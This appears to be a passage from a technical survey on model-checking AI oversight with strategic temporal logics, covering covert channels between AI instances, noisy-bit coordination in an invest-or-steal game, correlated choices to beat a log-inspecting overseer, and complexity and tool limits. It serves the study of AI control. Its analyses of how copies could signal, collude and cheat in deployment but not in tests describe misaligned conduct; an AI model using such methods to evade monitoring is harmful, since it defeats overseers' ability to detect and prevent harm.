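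ATL cannot compare runs, because it has no names for them. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2021) introduced HyperATL\* in *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* and later added strategy sharing to it. In HyperATL\*, ∀π means "for every run π", ∃π means "for some run π", and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π means that coalition A has a strategy for which every resulting run π satisfies the rest of the formula.

Suppose the states record everyone's latest actions. Let *act* stand for AI₁'s actions, *rest* for the actions of all other agents, including nature, and *obs* for what AI₂ sees. A strict version of noninterference is

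∀π₁. ∀π₂. G(rest_π₁ = rest_π₂) → G(obs_π₁ = obs_π₂).

This means that any two runs look the same to AI₂ if everyone except AI₁ acts the same in both.

In systems with random or unpredictable events, a common alternative is *generalized noninterference*. If AI₂ takes no actions of its own, the formula is

∀π₁. ∀π₂. ∃π₃. G(act_π₃ = act_π₁) ∧ G(obs_π₃ = obs_π₂).

Anything AI₂ might see is then compatible with anything AI₁ might do. Beutner and Finkbeiner object that π₃ may depend on everything AI₁ will ever do in it, while a real process has to respond step by step without seeing the future. Their *strategic noninterference* replaces the existence of a run with the existence of a strategy:

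∀π₁. ⟨⟨nature⟩⟩π₂. G(obs_π₁ = obs_π₂).

Nature must now reproduce AI₂'s observations as the second run unfolds, whatever AI₁ does in that run. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that this condition implies generalized noninterference if AI₁ can choose any of its actions in any state.

An untrusted AI₁ may also adapt its actions to what it sees. *Non-deducibility of strategies*, an older property that HyperATL\* can express, takes this into account:

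¬∃π₁. ⟨⟨AI₁⟩⟩π₂. F(obs_π₁ ≠ obs_π₂).

This property means that there is no sequence of observations that AI₁ can reliably keep AI₂ from seeing. If AI₁ had a strategy that prevented some sequence, AI₂ could conclude on seeing it that AI₁ was not following that strategy. The property also implies generalized noninterference.

But all of these formulas except the strict one can miss a noisy channel. Suppose AI₁ sends a bit, and nature sees it and may flip it before AI₂ reads it. AI₂ could read either value whatever AI₁ sent, so generalized noninterference, strategic noninterference and non-deducibility of strategies all hold, even if flips are rare and AI₂ nearly always reads the right value. The strict formula detects the channel because it holds nature's moves fixed. It also fails to hold when nature flips the bit exactly half the time, even though the bit AI₂ reads then carries no information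 about the one AI₁ sent. For a company claiming that its instances have no channel, this error is safer than missing a real one.

### Three levels of communication

If the company cannot show that there is no channel, the modeller has two further options.

| Level | What AI₂'s action may depend on | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | its own observations | no variable that AI₁ can affect and AI₂ can observe |
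| Limited channel | its own observations and a few symbols from AI₁ | a state variable with noise and a use counter |
| Full sharing | everything that either instance observes | a joint strategy based on combined observations |

For a limited channel with q symbols and at most k uses, the modeller can extend the game structure as follows:

- A state is a triple (s, c, u), where s is a state of the original structure, c is the symbol that has just arrived, or "none", and u is the number of uses left. At the start, c is "none" and u is k.
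- AI₁'s move is a pair (a, m), where a is an ordinary action and m is a symbol or "silent".
- If AI₁ sends a symbol while u is above 0, u falls by one and nature picks the symbol that arrives, which may differ from m. Otherwise c becomes "none".
- AI₂ observes c in addition to what it saw before.

This multiplies the number of states by at most (q + 1)(k + 1), which is 33 for two symbols and ten uses. Nature stays unbound, as with the noisy test signal earlier, unless the modeller assigns probabilities to its choices to calculate how likely harm is.

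A limit on uses may allow more information through than it seems. If AI₂ can tell when a symbol arrives, a channel that has one symbol and can be used at most once over 1,000 steps has 1,001 possible messages, one for each step and one for silence, which is almost ten bits. The modeller should count the sequences that AI₂ could observe, or let symbols arrive only at one fixed step if the company can enforce this.

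Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues offer another encoding in *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022). Each agent owns some variables and can make any of them visible or invisible to another agent during the run. To send a message, AI₁ sets a variable and makes it visible to AI₂. In their definition, an agent can also tell which variables it can currently see, so a yes-or-no variable can appear to AI₂ as true, false or hidden.

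#### Coalitions that share everything

Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010), in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, define a version of ATL for coalitions that communicate freely. A coalition has one joint strategy, which maps the combined history of its members' observations to an action for each member. They describe this as a virtual supervisor who collects all the observations and tells each member only what to do.

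In one example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, work for the same company. Each morning, they each get a short task or a long one, and they never both get the long one. After work, they have to pick up their child and do the shopping, but whoever has the long task finishes after the supermarket closes. The formula for "Alice and Bob can get both errands done" is true if they communicate. It is false under the usual semantics, where each of them has a separate strategy, because any plan they agree on beforehand fails for some assignment of tasks.

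The couple doesn't need full sharing, however. Alice only needs to send Bob one bit indicating whether she has the long task. If she has it, he shops and she picks up the child. Otherwise, they do the reverse.

Full sharing is useful as a worst case. If two instances cannot force harm even with all their observations combined, no channel between them, however large, would let them do so, provided it brings in no information from outside the coalition. Dima and colleagues use subjective ability, so the modeller also has to change the logic to use objective ability, which is the cautious choice for an untrusted AI.

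Their supervisor also leaves each member's own knowledge unchanged, so an agent that later joins a different coalition brings nothing it learned from the first. Real instances might remember what they received, so a modeller whose formula nests one coalition inside another should store the messages in the state.

Belardinelli and colleagues study a more limited kind of sharing, in which anything an outsider reveals to one member of a coalition is visible to all members. Members can still send each other private messages. This kind of sharing keeps model checking decidable, and it would suit a company that gives all its instances the same notices.

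### A noisy bit in the invest-or-steal example

In the invest-or-steal example, an AI whose instances share one strategy and cannot communicate has an expected payoff of at most 9/8. The figures below follow from the example's payoffs and are not published results.

Suppose each copy can read a bit that means "a copy has already been called". The bit starts clear, and the first copy sets it. Both copies can then follow the same strategy without knowing their roles in advance: invest if the bit is clear and steal if it is set. If they always read the bit correctly, the payoff is 3, the highest in the game, so full sharing could not improve on it.

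Now suppose that each reading is wrong with probability e, independently of the other:

- In the simulation, the bit is clear. The copy reads it correctly with probability 1 − e and invests. Otherwise it steals and gets 0.
- In the real decision, the bit is set. The copy reads it correctly with probability 1 − e and steals, for a payoff of 3. Otherwise it invests, for a payoff of 1.

The expected payoff is (1 − e)(3(1 − e) + e) = (1 − e)(3 − 2e). At e = 0.1, this is 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52, so a bit that is wrong one time in ten still gives the AI most of the benefit of a perfect bit.

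In information theory, the *capacity* of a channel is the highest rate, in bits per use, at which it can carry information with as few errors as desired over many uses. A channel that always delivers one of q symbols correctly has a capacity of log₂ q bits. For a bit that flips with probability e, the capacity is

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e),

which is about 0.53 bit at e = 0.1.

| Chance of a wrong reading, e | Capacity in bits per use | Best expected payoff | Chance of theft |
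|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 2.52 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 2.08 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.68 | 49% |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.125 | 19% |

Above e ≈ 0.36, the AI does better if it steals only some of the time when the bit looks set. At e = 0.4, the best probability of stealing in that case is 5/6. At e = 0.5, the bit is useless, so the result is the same as without a channel.

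### Why capacity can mislead

Noise reduces capacity much faster than it reduces the chance of theft. At e = 0.3, the channel loses 88% of its capacity, but the AI still steals the money 49% of the time. Capacity measures what a sender can achieve by spreading a message over many uses of the channel to correct errors. A single reading that is right more often than not already improves the AI's odds, so it doesn't need a long or reliable message.

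Two channels with the same capacity can also lead to different outcomes. Suppose the bit is never wrong, but with probability 0.47 a copy can't read it. This channel also has a capacity of 0.53 bit. The AI's best plan is to steal only if it can read the bit and the bit is set. This gives an expected payoff of 2.06 and a 53% chance of theft, compared with 2.52 and 81% for the bit that is wrong one time in ten.

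Averages over many sessions can be even more misleading. A channel that delivers one error-free bit in every 1,000 sessions carries an average of 0.001 bits per session. But if AI₁ can choose when to use the channel, it can save that bit for a session whose outcome depends on it.

For a single decision, the modeller can get a safer bound by counting the possible readings. Suppose the channel variable has N possible values and the instances read it at most r times in total. If the AI can randomise, instances without the channel could guess each reading at random and act as if the guess were real. Their guesses would all match the real readings with probability at least 1/Nʳ, so the channel can multiply the greatest possible chance of harm by at most Nʳ.

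In the invest-or-steal example, two copies each read one bit, so the factor is 2² = 4. Without a channel, an AI that cares only about theft steals with probability 1/2 each time and succeeds 25% of the time. With a perfect bit it always succeeds, which is the full fourfold increase the bound allows. The same bit would matter much less in a system where harm had at most a one-in-a-million chance without it, because it could raise that chance to at most four in a million.

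### Correlated play without messages

Instances that exchange no messages may still see each other's past actions. Suppose two instances each tamper with one of two logs, and the overseer inspects one. Harm follows only if both instances choose the same log and the overseer inspects the other. If the instances choose independently, they can guarantee at most a 25% chance of harm, by each tossing a fair coin. If they could both see the same coin toss, hidden from the overseer, they could raise this to 50%, because their choices would always match and the overseer would still have to guess.

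If the instances play this game many times, they might try to use past moves in place of the secret coin. This fails against an overseer who remembers every move, because the overseer has the same information. But if all the players have bounded recall, the instances may correlate their choices without the overseer detecting it. *Correlation through bounded recall strategies* (2013) shows that in some repeated games, this allows two players to hold a third below the payoff it could guarantee itself in a single round, even if all three have the same recall.

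Having more memory than its opponents doesn't always protect the third player. Peretz (2016), in *The Minmax Value in Three-Person Repeated Games with Stationary Bounded Recall*, describes games in which two opponents who choose independently can hold the third player's payoff down to 1, while the third player can guarantee itself only 0. For any multiple C, there is such a game in which opponents who recall k rounds can push the payoff of a player who recalls Ck rounds almost down to 0, if k is large enough.

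Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, prove a limit in the other direction, that the extent of the correlation is at most proportional to the opponents' recall divided by the recall of the player they are punishing. The two results are compatible because the game in the earlier one may depend on C, so that a slight correlation is enough to do great damage. In any one game, an overseer with sufficiently longer recall than the instances can make their gain from correlation as small as desired. The overseer's strategy has to use that longer history, so keeping a complete log without consulting it doesn't help.

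These theorems assume that the players choose their strategies independently, which copies of one model may not do. The copies could all follow the same complicated rule for choosing a log. If the overseer doesn't know the rule, it works like a shared secret coin, and the copies don't need to remember past rounds to use it. In the game with two logs, the overseer can keep the chance of harm to at most 50% per round, whatever the copies share, by inspecting each log with probability 1/2, independently in each round.

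## What the check costs and when no algorithm can do it

How much instances can tell one another affects both the verdict and whether an algorithm can reach one. An algorithm can always determine what two instances can force if they pool everything they observe, but no algorithm can do so for every model if they observe different things, remember all of it and cannot pool it. Where a check is possible, the computation it needs depends on the logic, how much the AI remembers and how the modeller writes the model down.

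An *explicit* model lists every state, as the tables for the running examples do. A *succinct* model lists variables and the rules for changing them, and can represent exponentially many states. Every entry below other than "undecidable" names a complexity class for which the check is complete.

| Logic | What strategies may depend on | Explicit model | Succinct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | the full state | P | EXP |
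| ATL | the current observation | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |
| ATL | the current observation and one of k memory states | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |
| ATL\* | the current observation | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| ATL\* | the current observation and one of k memory states | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Strategy Logic with operators for knowledge | the current observation | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |
| ATL and ATL\* | a finite memory of any size | undecidable | undecidable |
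| ATL and ATL\* | all observations so far | undecidable | undecidable |

The new classes are:

- **Δ₂ᵖ**: problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may put questions to an *oracle*, an imaginary helper that answers any NP question in one step.
- **EXP**: problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.
- **NEXP**: the exponential counterpart of NP, in which every "yes" answer has evidence that an algorithm can verify in exponential time.
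- **P^NEXP**: the same as Δ₂ᵖ, except that the oracle answers NEXP questions.
- **AEXP(poly)**: problems for exponential-time algorithms that may switch a polynomial number of times between "there is a choice" and "for every choice".

He and colleagues proved the succinct results for strategies that depend on the current observation. They credit the EXP result for ATL with the full state to van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge. The explicit results for k memory states and the result for finite memory of any size come from *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*. The succinct entries for k memory states, which apply to objective ability, follow from the b-bit construction described earlier, because a modeller can add the memory to the description as a few extra variables.

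### Explicit models

When the AI's observation is limited, a checker has to search for a whole strategy. To check ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm for a memoryless AI, it can guess one action for each observation, delete the AI's other actions, and test whether every remaining run reaches harm. The guess is short and the test is fast, so this is a single NP question.

Nested formulas need more queries. The formula ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm means the overseer can keep the AI out of every state from which it could force harm. The checker first queries the inner formula in each state, labels the states with the results, and then queries the outer formula. Because later queries depend on earlier results, the general problem belongs to Δ₂ᵖ.

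In ATL\*, testing a guessed strategy against a combination of temporal goals already takes PSPACE. In Strategy Logic, the quantifiers make the check hard. "Harm is preventable" has the form ∃y ∀x, so the checker has to find an overseer strategy and then verify that no AI strategy defeats it. A formula can alternate between ∃ and ∀ any number of times, which is why the check takes PSPACE.

A verdict that ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm is true is also easier for others to verify than a verdict that it is false. If the AI can force harm, the checker can print the strategy, and anyone can quickly confirm that it works. In general, no evidence of similar length is known for the opposite verdict, so a company that relies on ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm has to trust that the checker searched correctly.

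Giving the AI k memory states leaves the complexity class unchanged but greatly increases the work. An AI with ten observations and two actions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memoryless strategies. With two memory states, it chooses an action and a next memory state for each of 20 combinations of observation and memory state, which gives 4²⁰ strategies, or about a trillion. With three memory states, there are 6³⁰ strategies, or about 2 × 10²³.

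The result for k memory states also depends on two conventions. First, the input gives k in *unary*, as k strokes. In ordinary digits, a million memory states would take only seven characters to write, so the guessed machine could be exponentially larger than the input. Second, the result treats the number of agents as fixed, because a coalition of r agents with k memory states each multiplies the number of states to examine by kʳ. Five agents with ten memory states each multiply it by 100,000.

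If agents see the full state, memory doesn't affect the complexity of checking ATL formulas. For ATL\*, memory raises the complexity from PSPACE to 2EXPTIME, which allows running times such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for an input of size n.

### Succinct models

A system with a succinct description may still need a long strategy. An AI that observes 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million possible observations, and a memoryless strategy needs an entry for each one. With two actions to choose from, the number of possible strategies has 315,653 digits. The NP question from the explicit case becomes a NEXP question.

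Huang, Chen and Su claimed that checking ATL and ATL\* with memoryless strategies on succinct models is NEXP-complete, but He and colleagues corrected this result, finding that both halves of the proof fail. The proof of NEXP-hardness used a formula about the next step only, and checking such a formula is just PSPACE-complete. The proof of membership in NEXP described a computation with polynomially many alternations, which places the problem in AEXP(poly) rather than NEXP.

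The correction matters for nested formulas. A single ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harm is still one NEXP question, because one strategy is enough to prove a "yes" answer. The proof that the full problem is harder uses a chain of nested coalition operators with negations in between, so evaluating each level means checking whether a coalition *lacks* an ability at the level below.

Formulas about the next step are easier to check. Checking ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩X harm on an explicit model takes polynomial time for objective ability, even if the AI's observations are limited, because only its action in the current state matters and any action available there can be part of some uniform strategy. On a succinct model, the check for objective ability is PSPACE-complete, the same as with perfect information. The check for subjective ability is P^NEXP-complete on a succinct model, because one strategy has to succeed from every state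 that some member of the coalition cannot rule out. Objective ability is the cautious reading for an untrusted AI, and in this case it is also easier to check.

For Strategy Logic, the complexity of the check is AEXP(poly), because each quantifier chooses a table that may be exponentially long and a formula can contain many quantifiers. The knowledge operators don't cause this complexity, since He and colleagues prove the same lower bound without them. Partial binding, which leaves chosen agents unrestricted, doesn't raise it either.

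A fast algorithm for the explicit check remains conceivable, because nobody has proved that any NP problem needs more than polynomial time. For succinct models, a polynomial-time algorithm is provably impossible, because EXP contains problems that no such algorithm solves, and both P^NEXP and AEXP(poly) contain all of EXP. These results describe the worst case, so a particular model may be much easier to check.

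### Why perfect recall can make the check impossible

*Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* proves its result using *Turing machines*. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with finitely many internal states and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever halts when started on an empty tape. The proof turns any such machine into a finite game structure with three agents, in which ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok holds exactly if the machine never halts on an empty tape. An algorithm that could always check this formula would solve the halting problem.

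A finite structure cannot store an unlimited tape in its states, so the proof spreads the tape over many runs. Agent 3, who is outside the brackets, chooses which place on the tape a run will follow. It moves right past cells and the gaps between them, then stops, and from then on the run shows what happens at that place. The whole tape at a given step can be read by comparing all the runs at that step.

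Agent 1 sees only a mark whenever agent 3 reaches a new cell, and agent 2 sees only a mark whenever agent 3 reaches a new gap. Neither sees what a cell contains.

| Place that the run follows | Marks seen by agent 1 | Marks seen by agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| left end of the tape | 0 | 0 |
| cell 1 | 1 | 0 |
| gap 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cell 2 | 2 | 1 |
| gap 2 | 2 | 2 |

Agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the gap to its right, and agent 2 cannot tell a gap from the cell to its right. Each agent's strategy must be uniform, so it links the neighbouring places that the agent cannot tell apart, and together the two strategies link the whole tape.

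Suppose the machine's head is on cell 1 and the machine's next step moves it to cell 2. The structure enforces this as follows:

1. In the run that follows cell 1, agent 1 has to name the machine's correct next step. Any other action leads to an error state, where "ok" is false.
2. Agent 1 has seen the same things in the run that follows gap 1, so it names the same step there. The gap stores it.
3. In gap 1, agent 2 now has to name the stored step to avoid an error.
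4. Agent 2 has seen the same things in the run that follows cell 2, so it names the same step there. Cell 2 now contains the head and the machine's new internal state.

The agents swap roles for a step to the left. Everywhere else, both must do nothing. If the machine halts, no action avoids the error in the cell under the head. Agents 1 and 2 can therefore keep "ok" true forever only if the machine runs forever and both follow its computation exactly. The uniformity condition makes them agree, even though they exchange no messages.

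The strategies are ordinary programs. Each agent counts the steps so far, simulates the machine for that many steps and works out what to do at its own place on the tape. Checking is difficult because the agents' two kinds of ignorance overlap but are not identical.

#### How many agents the proof needs

The proof needs two agents with different views inside the brackets and a third agent outside them. In a model of AI oversight, the first two could be instances that each work from their own input, and the third could be the users who supply it. Undecidability extends beyond G formulas to goals of reaching some target, such as ⟨⟨AI₁, AI₂⟩⟩F harm. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* cites an older proof of this by Peterson, Reif and Azhar. The problem stays undecidable when both instances must use the same strategy if their inputs include an instance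 number, because a shared strategy can then imitate any pair of separate ones.

For a single AI with perfect recall, the check remains possible. Such an AI only has to track the set of states it might be in, so the checker can build a larger structure from these sets and work backwards through it in exponential time.

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for *every* structure, but many structures are easy to check. In the test-then-deploy example, every run ends within a few steps in off, done or harm, so only finitely many histories matter and a checker could try every strategy. The same holds for any model in which the company enforces a fixed limit on the number of steps, although the number of strategies grows very fast with that limit.

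#### Finite memory of any size

Every real system has finite memory, so a modeller might allow only finite machines. This makes the check decidable if the number of memory states is fixed. But *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* sketches a proof that the check is still undecidable if the machines may be of any finite size and the game has at least three players.

The proof uses the earlier game, in which two partners each receive a signal and must then write out the contents of a computer's memory. A third player secretly chooses one of three checks. The first tests whether the partners start with the right memory contents. The second tests whether they write the same thing when their signals arrive together. The third tests whether the second partner's answer is one computing step ahead of the first's when the second partner's signal arrives one round later. The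 partners don't know which check they face, so they have to be right in every round.

The partners can win with finite memory exactly if the computation eventually repeats itself. Finite machines can follow a repeating computation forever, but on one that never repeats, a machine with k memory states runs out of different answers after k rounds. No algorithm can decide for every computation whether it repeats.

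For a formula such as ⟨⟨AI₁, AI₂⟩⟩F harm, a search can still find a plan that forces harm if one exists. This argument follows from the definitions and is not a published result. Suppose the instances have strategies that force harm with perfect recall. The other agents have finitely many options at each step, so harm must occur within some number N of steps in every run that follows those strategies. (By *König's lemma*, a tree with finitely many branches at each point and no endless path is finite.) The instances then only need instructions for histories of up to N steps, which fit into finite machines. A checker that tries one memory state, then two, then three will eventually find such a plan. If none exists, the search never ends, so it cannot show the company that the instances are unable to force harm.

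### Arrangements that keep the check possible

Researchers have found several kinds of structure in which teams with perfect recall can still be checked. Each restricts how far the members' information may diverge.

*Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* proves the first result, that ATL\* is decidable when agents have *hierarchical observation*. This means the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as everyone below. Formally, if a ranks above b, any two states that a cannot tell apart also look the same to b. A checker can work from the innermost coalition outwards, and at each stage only that coalition's members have to fit the ranking, because the algorithm treats everyone else as part of nature.

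A group of instances could meet this condition if a lead instance saw everything its assistants saw, and each assistant saw everything the next one saw. Two assistants working in parallel on different files violate it, because each sees something the other doesn't. The same is true of agents 1 and 2 in the Turing-machine proof.

The paper also allows two weaker conditions that take memory into account. With *static hierarchical information*, agents are ranked by what they know from their whole history, so an instance that sees less now may still rank higher because of what it saw before. With *dynamic hierarchical information*, the ranking may change during a run, for example when one instance hands over the full project log to another and stops receiving updates. Instances that see different things all day and exchange complete logs every night would meet only a still weaker condition, under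 which a ranking keeps recurring but does not always exist. Under that condition, solving a game is known to be decidable only if every agent can tell whether a run counts as a win.

Even under a fixed ranking, the check's running time is *nonelementary*, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it. Such towers grow very quickly. Starting from 4 and repeatedly raising 2 to the latest result gives 16, then 65,536, then a number with 19,729 digits.

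The paper also covers a version of ATL\* in which earlier strategies stay in force when a later quantifier introduces another. This logic can express "harm is preventable", ∃y ∀x, for an overseer and an AI who both have perfect recall. The check is decidable if the agents in the inner quantifiers see at least as much as those in the outer ones. Here the AI is in the inner quantifier, so it would have to see at least as much as the overseer, which is the opposite of what a company wants. The modeller can avoid this condition by checking ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G safe instead. Against an AI with recall, this formula has the same truth value as the original claim, and it is decidable because it has only one agent inside the brackets.

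#### Broadcast

A *broadcast* system sends the same information to everyone. Under the related condition of public actions, every agent sees what every other agent does. If actions are public and the structure is deterministic, agents can be unsure only about where the run started, because the starting state and the actions together determine everything else. Their private information therefore cannot keep growing as it does in the Turing-machine proof.

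Belardinelli and colleagues generalise broadcast to the sharing described earlier, in which all members of a set A see whatever an outsider reveals to one of them. They call such structures *A-cast* systems. Members may still start with different information. The check is decidable for formulas in which every coalition contains only members of A. This holds because the members know in common everything they would know by pooling their observations, for runs with the same start and the same joint strategy.

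Under this condition, AI instances could each have a different initial prompt, but every later user message and tool result would have to reach all of them. Instances that each talk to their own user don't meet the condition.

#### Pooled observations

The check is also decidable if all members of the coalition have the same information, whether they see the same things or share everything they see. The coalition then acts like one agent with a better view, so the modeller can use the method for a single AI. Logicians call what a group would know by pooling its observations *distributed knowledge*. In the version of ATL by Dima, Enea and Guelev, described in the section on communication, a coalition acts on its distributed knowledge.

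Changing the real system to meet one of these conditions could make it less safe. If a company let its instances read one another's observations, the check would become decidable, but the instances would gain the channel the company wanted to exclude. A modeller can instead add the channel only in the model, as the worst case described earlier. If ⟨⟨AI₁, AI₂⟩⟩F harm is then true, the modeller learns only that the instances could force harm if they pooled their observations.

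### Adding probabilities

Adding probabilities to the model makes the check undecidable in more cases. *Probabilistic ATL* (PATL) attaches a threshold to the brackets, so that ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩^≥0.2 F harm means that the AI has a strategy that leads to harm with probability at least 20%, whatever the other agents do. In *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments*, Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2023) prove that the check is Δ₂ᵖ-complete if the agents inside the brackets use deterministic memoryless strategies, the same class as for ATL without probabilities.

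The algorithm is also similar. It guesses a strategy for the coalition, deletes the actions the strategy doesn't use, and merges all other agents into one opponent who sees everything. This leaves a *Markov decision process*, a model with a single decision-maker and random transitions, for which good methods exist.

Restricting the AI to deterministic strategies can change whether a formula is true. In the test-then-deploy example with its random draws restored, a deterministic AI that sees only "a session" can do harm with probability at most 0.20, by always cheating, so the formula ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩^≥0.21 F harm is false. If the AI may randomise, the formula is true, because an AI that cheats with probability 0.546 in each session does harm with probability 0.221.

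Belardinelli and colleagues report that, with perfect recall, the check for PATL\*, the larger language, is undecidable even for a single agent. The check must now track how likely the AI is to be in each state, as well as which states are possible, and those likelihoods can take infinitely many values. A fixed limit on the number of steps again makes the check possible.

#### Finding the worst strategy for a forgetful AI

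If the AI may randomise, finding its most harmful strategy means maximising a polynomial, as *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* explains. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of the choices that lead to it, so the expected payoff is a polynomial in the AI's choice probabilities. Its degree is at most the number of decisions the AI can face in one run, which is three in the test-then-deploy example.

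The translation also works in reverse, turning a polynomial into a decision problem. A random draw picks one of the polynomial's terms, and the AI makes one decision for each factor in that term. The AI receives the term's coefficient multiplied by the number of terms if every decision matches its factor, and nothing otherwise. Its expected payoff is then the original polynomial.

An example shows why this is hard. Suppose an AI chooses twice from the same set of options and doesn't remember the first choice when it makes the second. It scores 1 if the two options are compatible and 0 otherwise, and no option is compatible with itself. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, its best expected score is 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group of options that are all compatible with one another. Finding k is known as the *clique problem* and is NP-hard. Two copies of the AI that share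 a strategy and have to pick compatible options face the same problem.

The paper gives these results for the question whether some strategy reaches a given expected payoff:

- The question is NP-hard even if the AI has a single information set and the decision tree is only three steps deep. It remains NP-hard without absentmindedness, as long as the AI forgets some of what it knew.
- The exact question is complete for *∃ℝ*, the class of problems equivalent to asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class lies between NP and PSPACE.
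- If a small error is allowed, the question is in NP.

The exact question may be harder than NP because the best probabilities can be irrational, so nobody can write them down in full as evidence. Even in the running example, the most harmful p is the irrational number 3/4 − √6/12.

The question is NP-complete even when a small error is allowed. In the example with compatible options, the best scores for groups of size k and k + 1 differ by 1/(k(k + 1)), so an answer accurate to within 1/n² would solve the clique problem. If the AI had perfect recall, an algorithm could find its best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree.

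A forgetful opponent also makes the overseer's task harder. Solving a *zero-sum* game between the overseer and the AI, where one side's gain is the other's loss, is NP-hard if either player has imperfect recall.

Some examples are still easy despite these results. An AI with one observation and two actions has only one probability to choose, and the maximum of a one-variable polynomial is easy to find. The problem gets harder as the number of actions and observations grows.

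#### Settling for an equilibrium

A modeller who cannot find the best strategy can look for an equilibrium instead. The causal decision theory equilibria described earlier are exactly the points that satisfy the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, which here means that no small change in the AI's probabilities raises its payoff at a rate above zero. Finding such a point to high precision is complete for *CLS* (continuous local search), the class of problems no harder than finding a point where gradient descent on a smooth function stops. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most improves the result.

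The same complexity class applies to copies of a model that work as a team. In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium in which interchangeable team members behave alike is CLS-complete. CLS-complete problems always have a solution and are probably easier than NP-complete ones, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for them.

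Finding an equilibrium doesn't establish an upper limit on the harm the AI could do, because there may be several equilibria. In the test-then-deploy example, cheating with probability 0.447 is an equilibrium with an expected payoff of 2.43, and always cheating is another, with a payoff of 2.00. If the AI always cheats, complying once has a value of 1.8, summed over the points where the AI might be, compared with 2.0 for cheating, so it has no reason to change. A gradient method that starts above p ≈ 0.98 converges to always cheating. An equilibrium can suggest where a trained AI might settle, but an upper limit on harm requires the polynomial's global maximum or a proven upper bound on it.

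## Getting an answer from tools and approximations

Whether a company's check will finish depends on the model and the program, and can't be predicted from worst-case complexity alone. The available programs are mostly research prototypes, and each supports only some combinations of information, memory and strategy sharing. A modeller often has to check a slightly different question from the intended one, and then needs to know whether the answer also applies to the original question.

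### What the tools support

| Tool | Logic | What strategies may depend on | Can copies share a strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | ATL with operators for knowledge | the current observation | no |
| MCMAS-SLK | Strategy Logic with operators for knowledge | the current observation | yes, by binding them to one variable |
| STV | ATL | the current observation | no |
| HyMASMC | HyperATL\*ₛ | all states so far, fully visible | yes, through a sharing constraint |
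| VITAMIN | several, including ATL and Strategy Logic | depends on the module | depends on the module |

MCMAS is one of the oldest and most widely used of these tools. It reads a succinct description of the system and stores sets of states as *binary decision diagrams*, compact graphs that represent yes-or-no functions of many variables. According to *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023), it then searches the uniform strategies exhaustively.

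*MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) extended the model checker MCMAS to Strategy Logic, so a modeller can check "harm is preventable" (∃y ∀x) with several instances bound to the same strategy x. The largest run used the dining cryptographers protocol, which lets people at a dinner find out whether one of them paid, without revealing who. With 17 diners, the model had about 9.4 million reachable states, and the check took 768 seconds on a desktop with 8 GB of memory. But the formula quantified every strategy with ∀, so the program didn't have to find a strategy for one agent that works against every strategy of the others.

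Formulas that mix ∃ and ∀ can be far harder. Čermák and colleagues used the program to look for a cake-cutting protocol that divides the cake fairly in every Nash equilibrium. It could handle two agents and a cake of size 2. It failed at size 3, where the system has only 29 reachable states, because the diagrams grew to about a billion nodes. So the number of states is a poor guide to running time.

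Binding copies to one variable in MCMAS-SLK may also have less effect than a modeller expects. The program stores one action for each group of linked states, where two states are linked if at least one of the sharing agents cannot tell them apart, directly or through a chain of such pairs. Suppose copy T acts in a single compulsory test and copy L in real use, and each sees "a session" on its own turn and "idle" otherwise. T can tell the two states apart because it is idle in one of them, and so can L. Nothing links the states, so the shared strategy may prescribe complying in the test and cheating in real use, as if each copy knew its role. The modeller can fix this by showing both copies "a session" in both states and ignoring the action of whichever copy isn't on turn. (This example follows from the tool's definitions and is not a published result.)

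Beutner and Finkbeiner built the tool HyMASMC for their logic with sharing constraints. They compared it with an older tool, MCMAS-SL[1G], a relative of MCMAS-SLK for a fragment of Strategy Logic. In the largest comparison, a scheduler had to keep five agents from waiting for ever, and the structure had 15,552 states, of which 113 were reachable. HyMASMC took 347 seconds, while MCMAS-SL[1G] had not finished after an hour. With two agents, MCMAS-SL[1G] was faster, taking 0.11 seconds against HyMASMC's 0.41.

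STV searches more selectively than MCMAS. Its DominoDFS algorithm builds a strategy piece by piece and drops a piece if another covers the same starting states and leads to a smaller set of outcomes. Nat-STV, a newer tool from the same circle of researchers, handles natural strategies, the short rule lists described earlier. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (2025) cites it as presented by Kaminski, Kurpiewski and Jamroga in August 2025.

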